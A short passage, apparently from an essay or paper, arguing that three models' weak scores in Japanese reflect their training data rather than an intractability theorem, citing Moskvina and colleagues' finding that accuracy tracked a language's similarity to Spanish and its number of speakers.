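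Failures need the same scrutiny, because they support applying the theorem only if intractability explains them better than the alternatives do. It doesn't for the models' poor scores in Japanese. All three models did much better on the same questions in Spanish, and Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how similar a language was to Spanish. Accuracy also depended on how many people speak the language, especially for languages not written in the Latin alphabet. We would expect such differences if the scores reflected the training data, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them.
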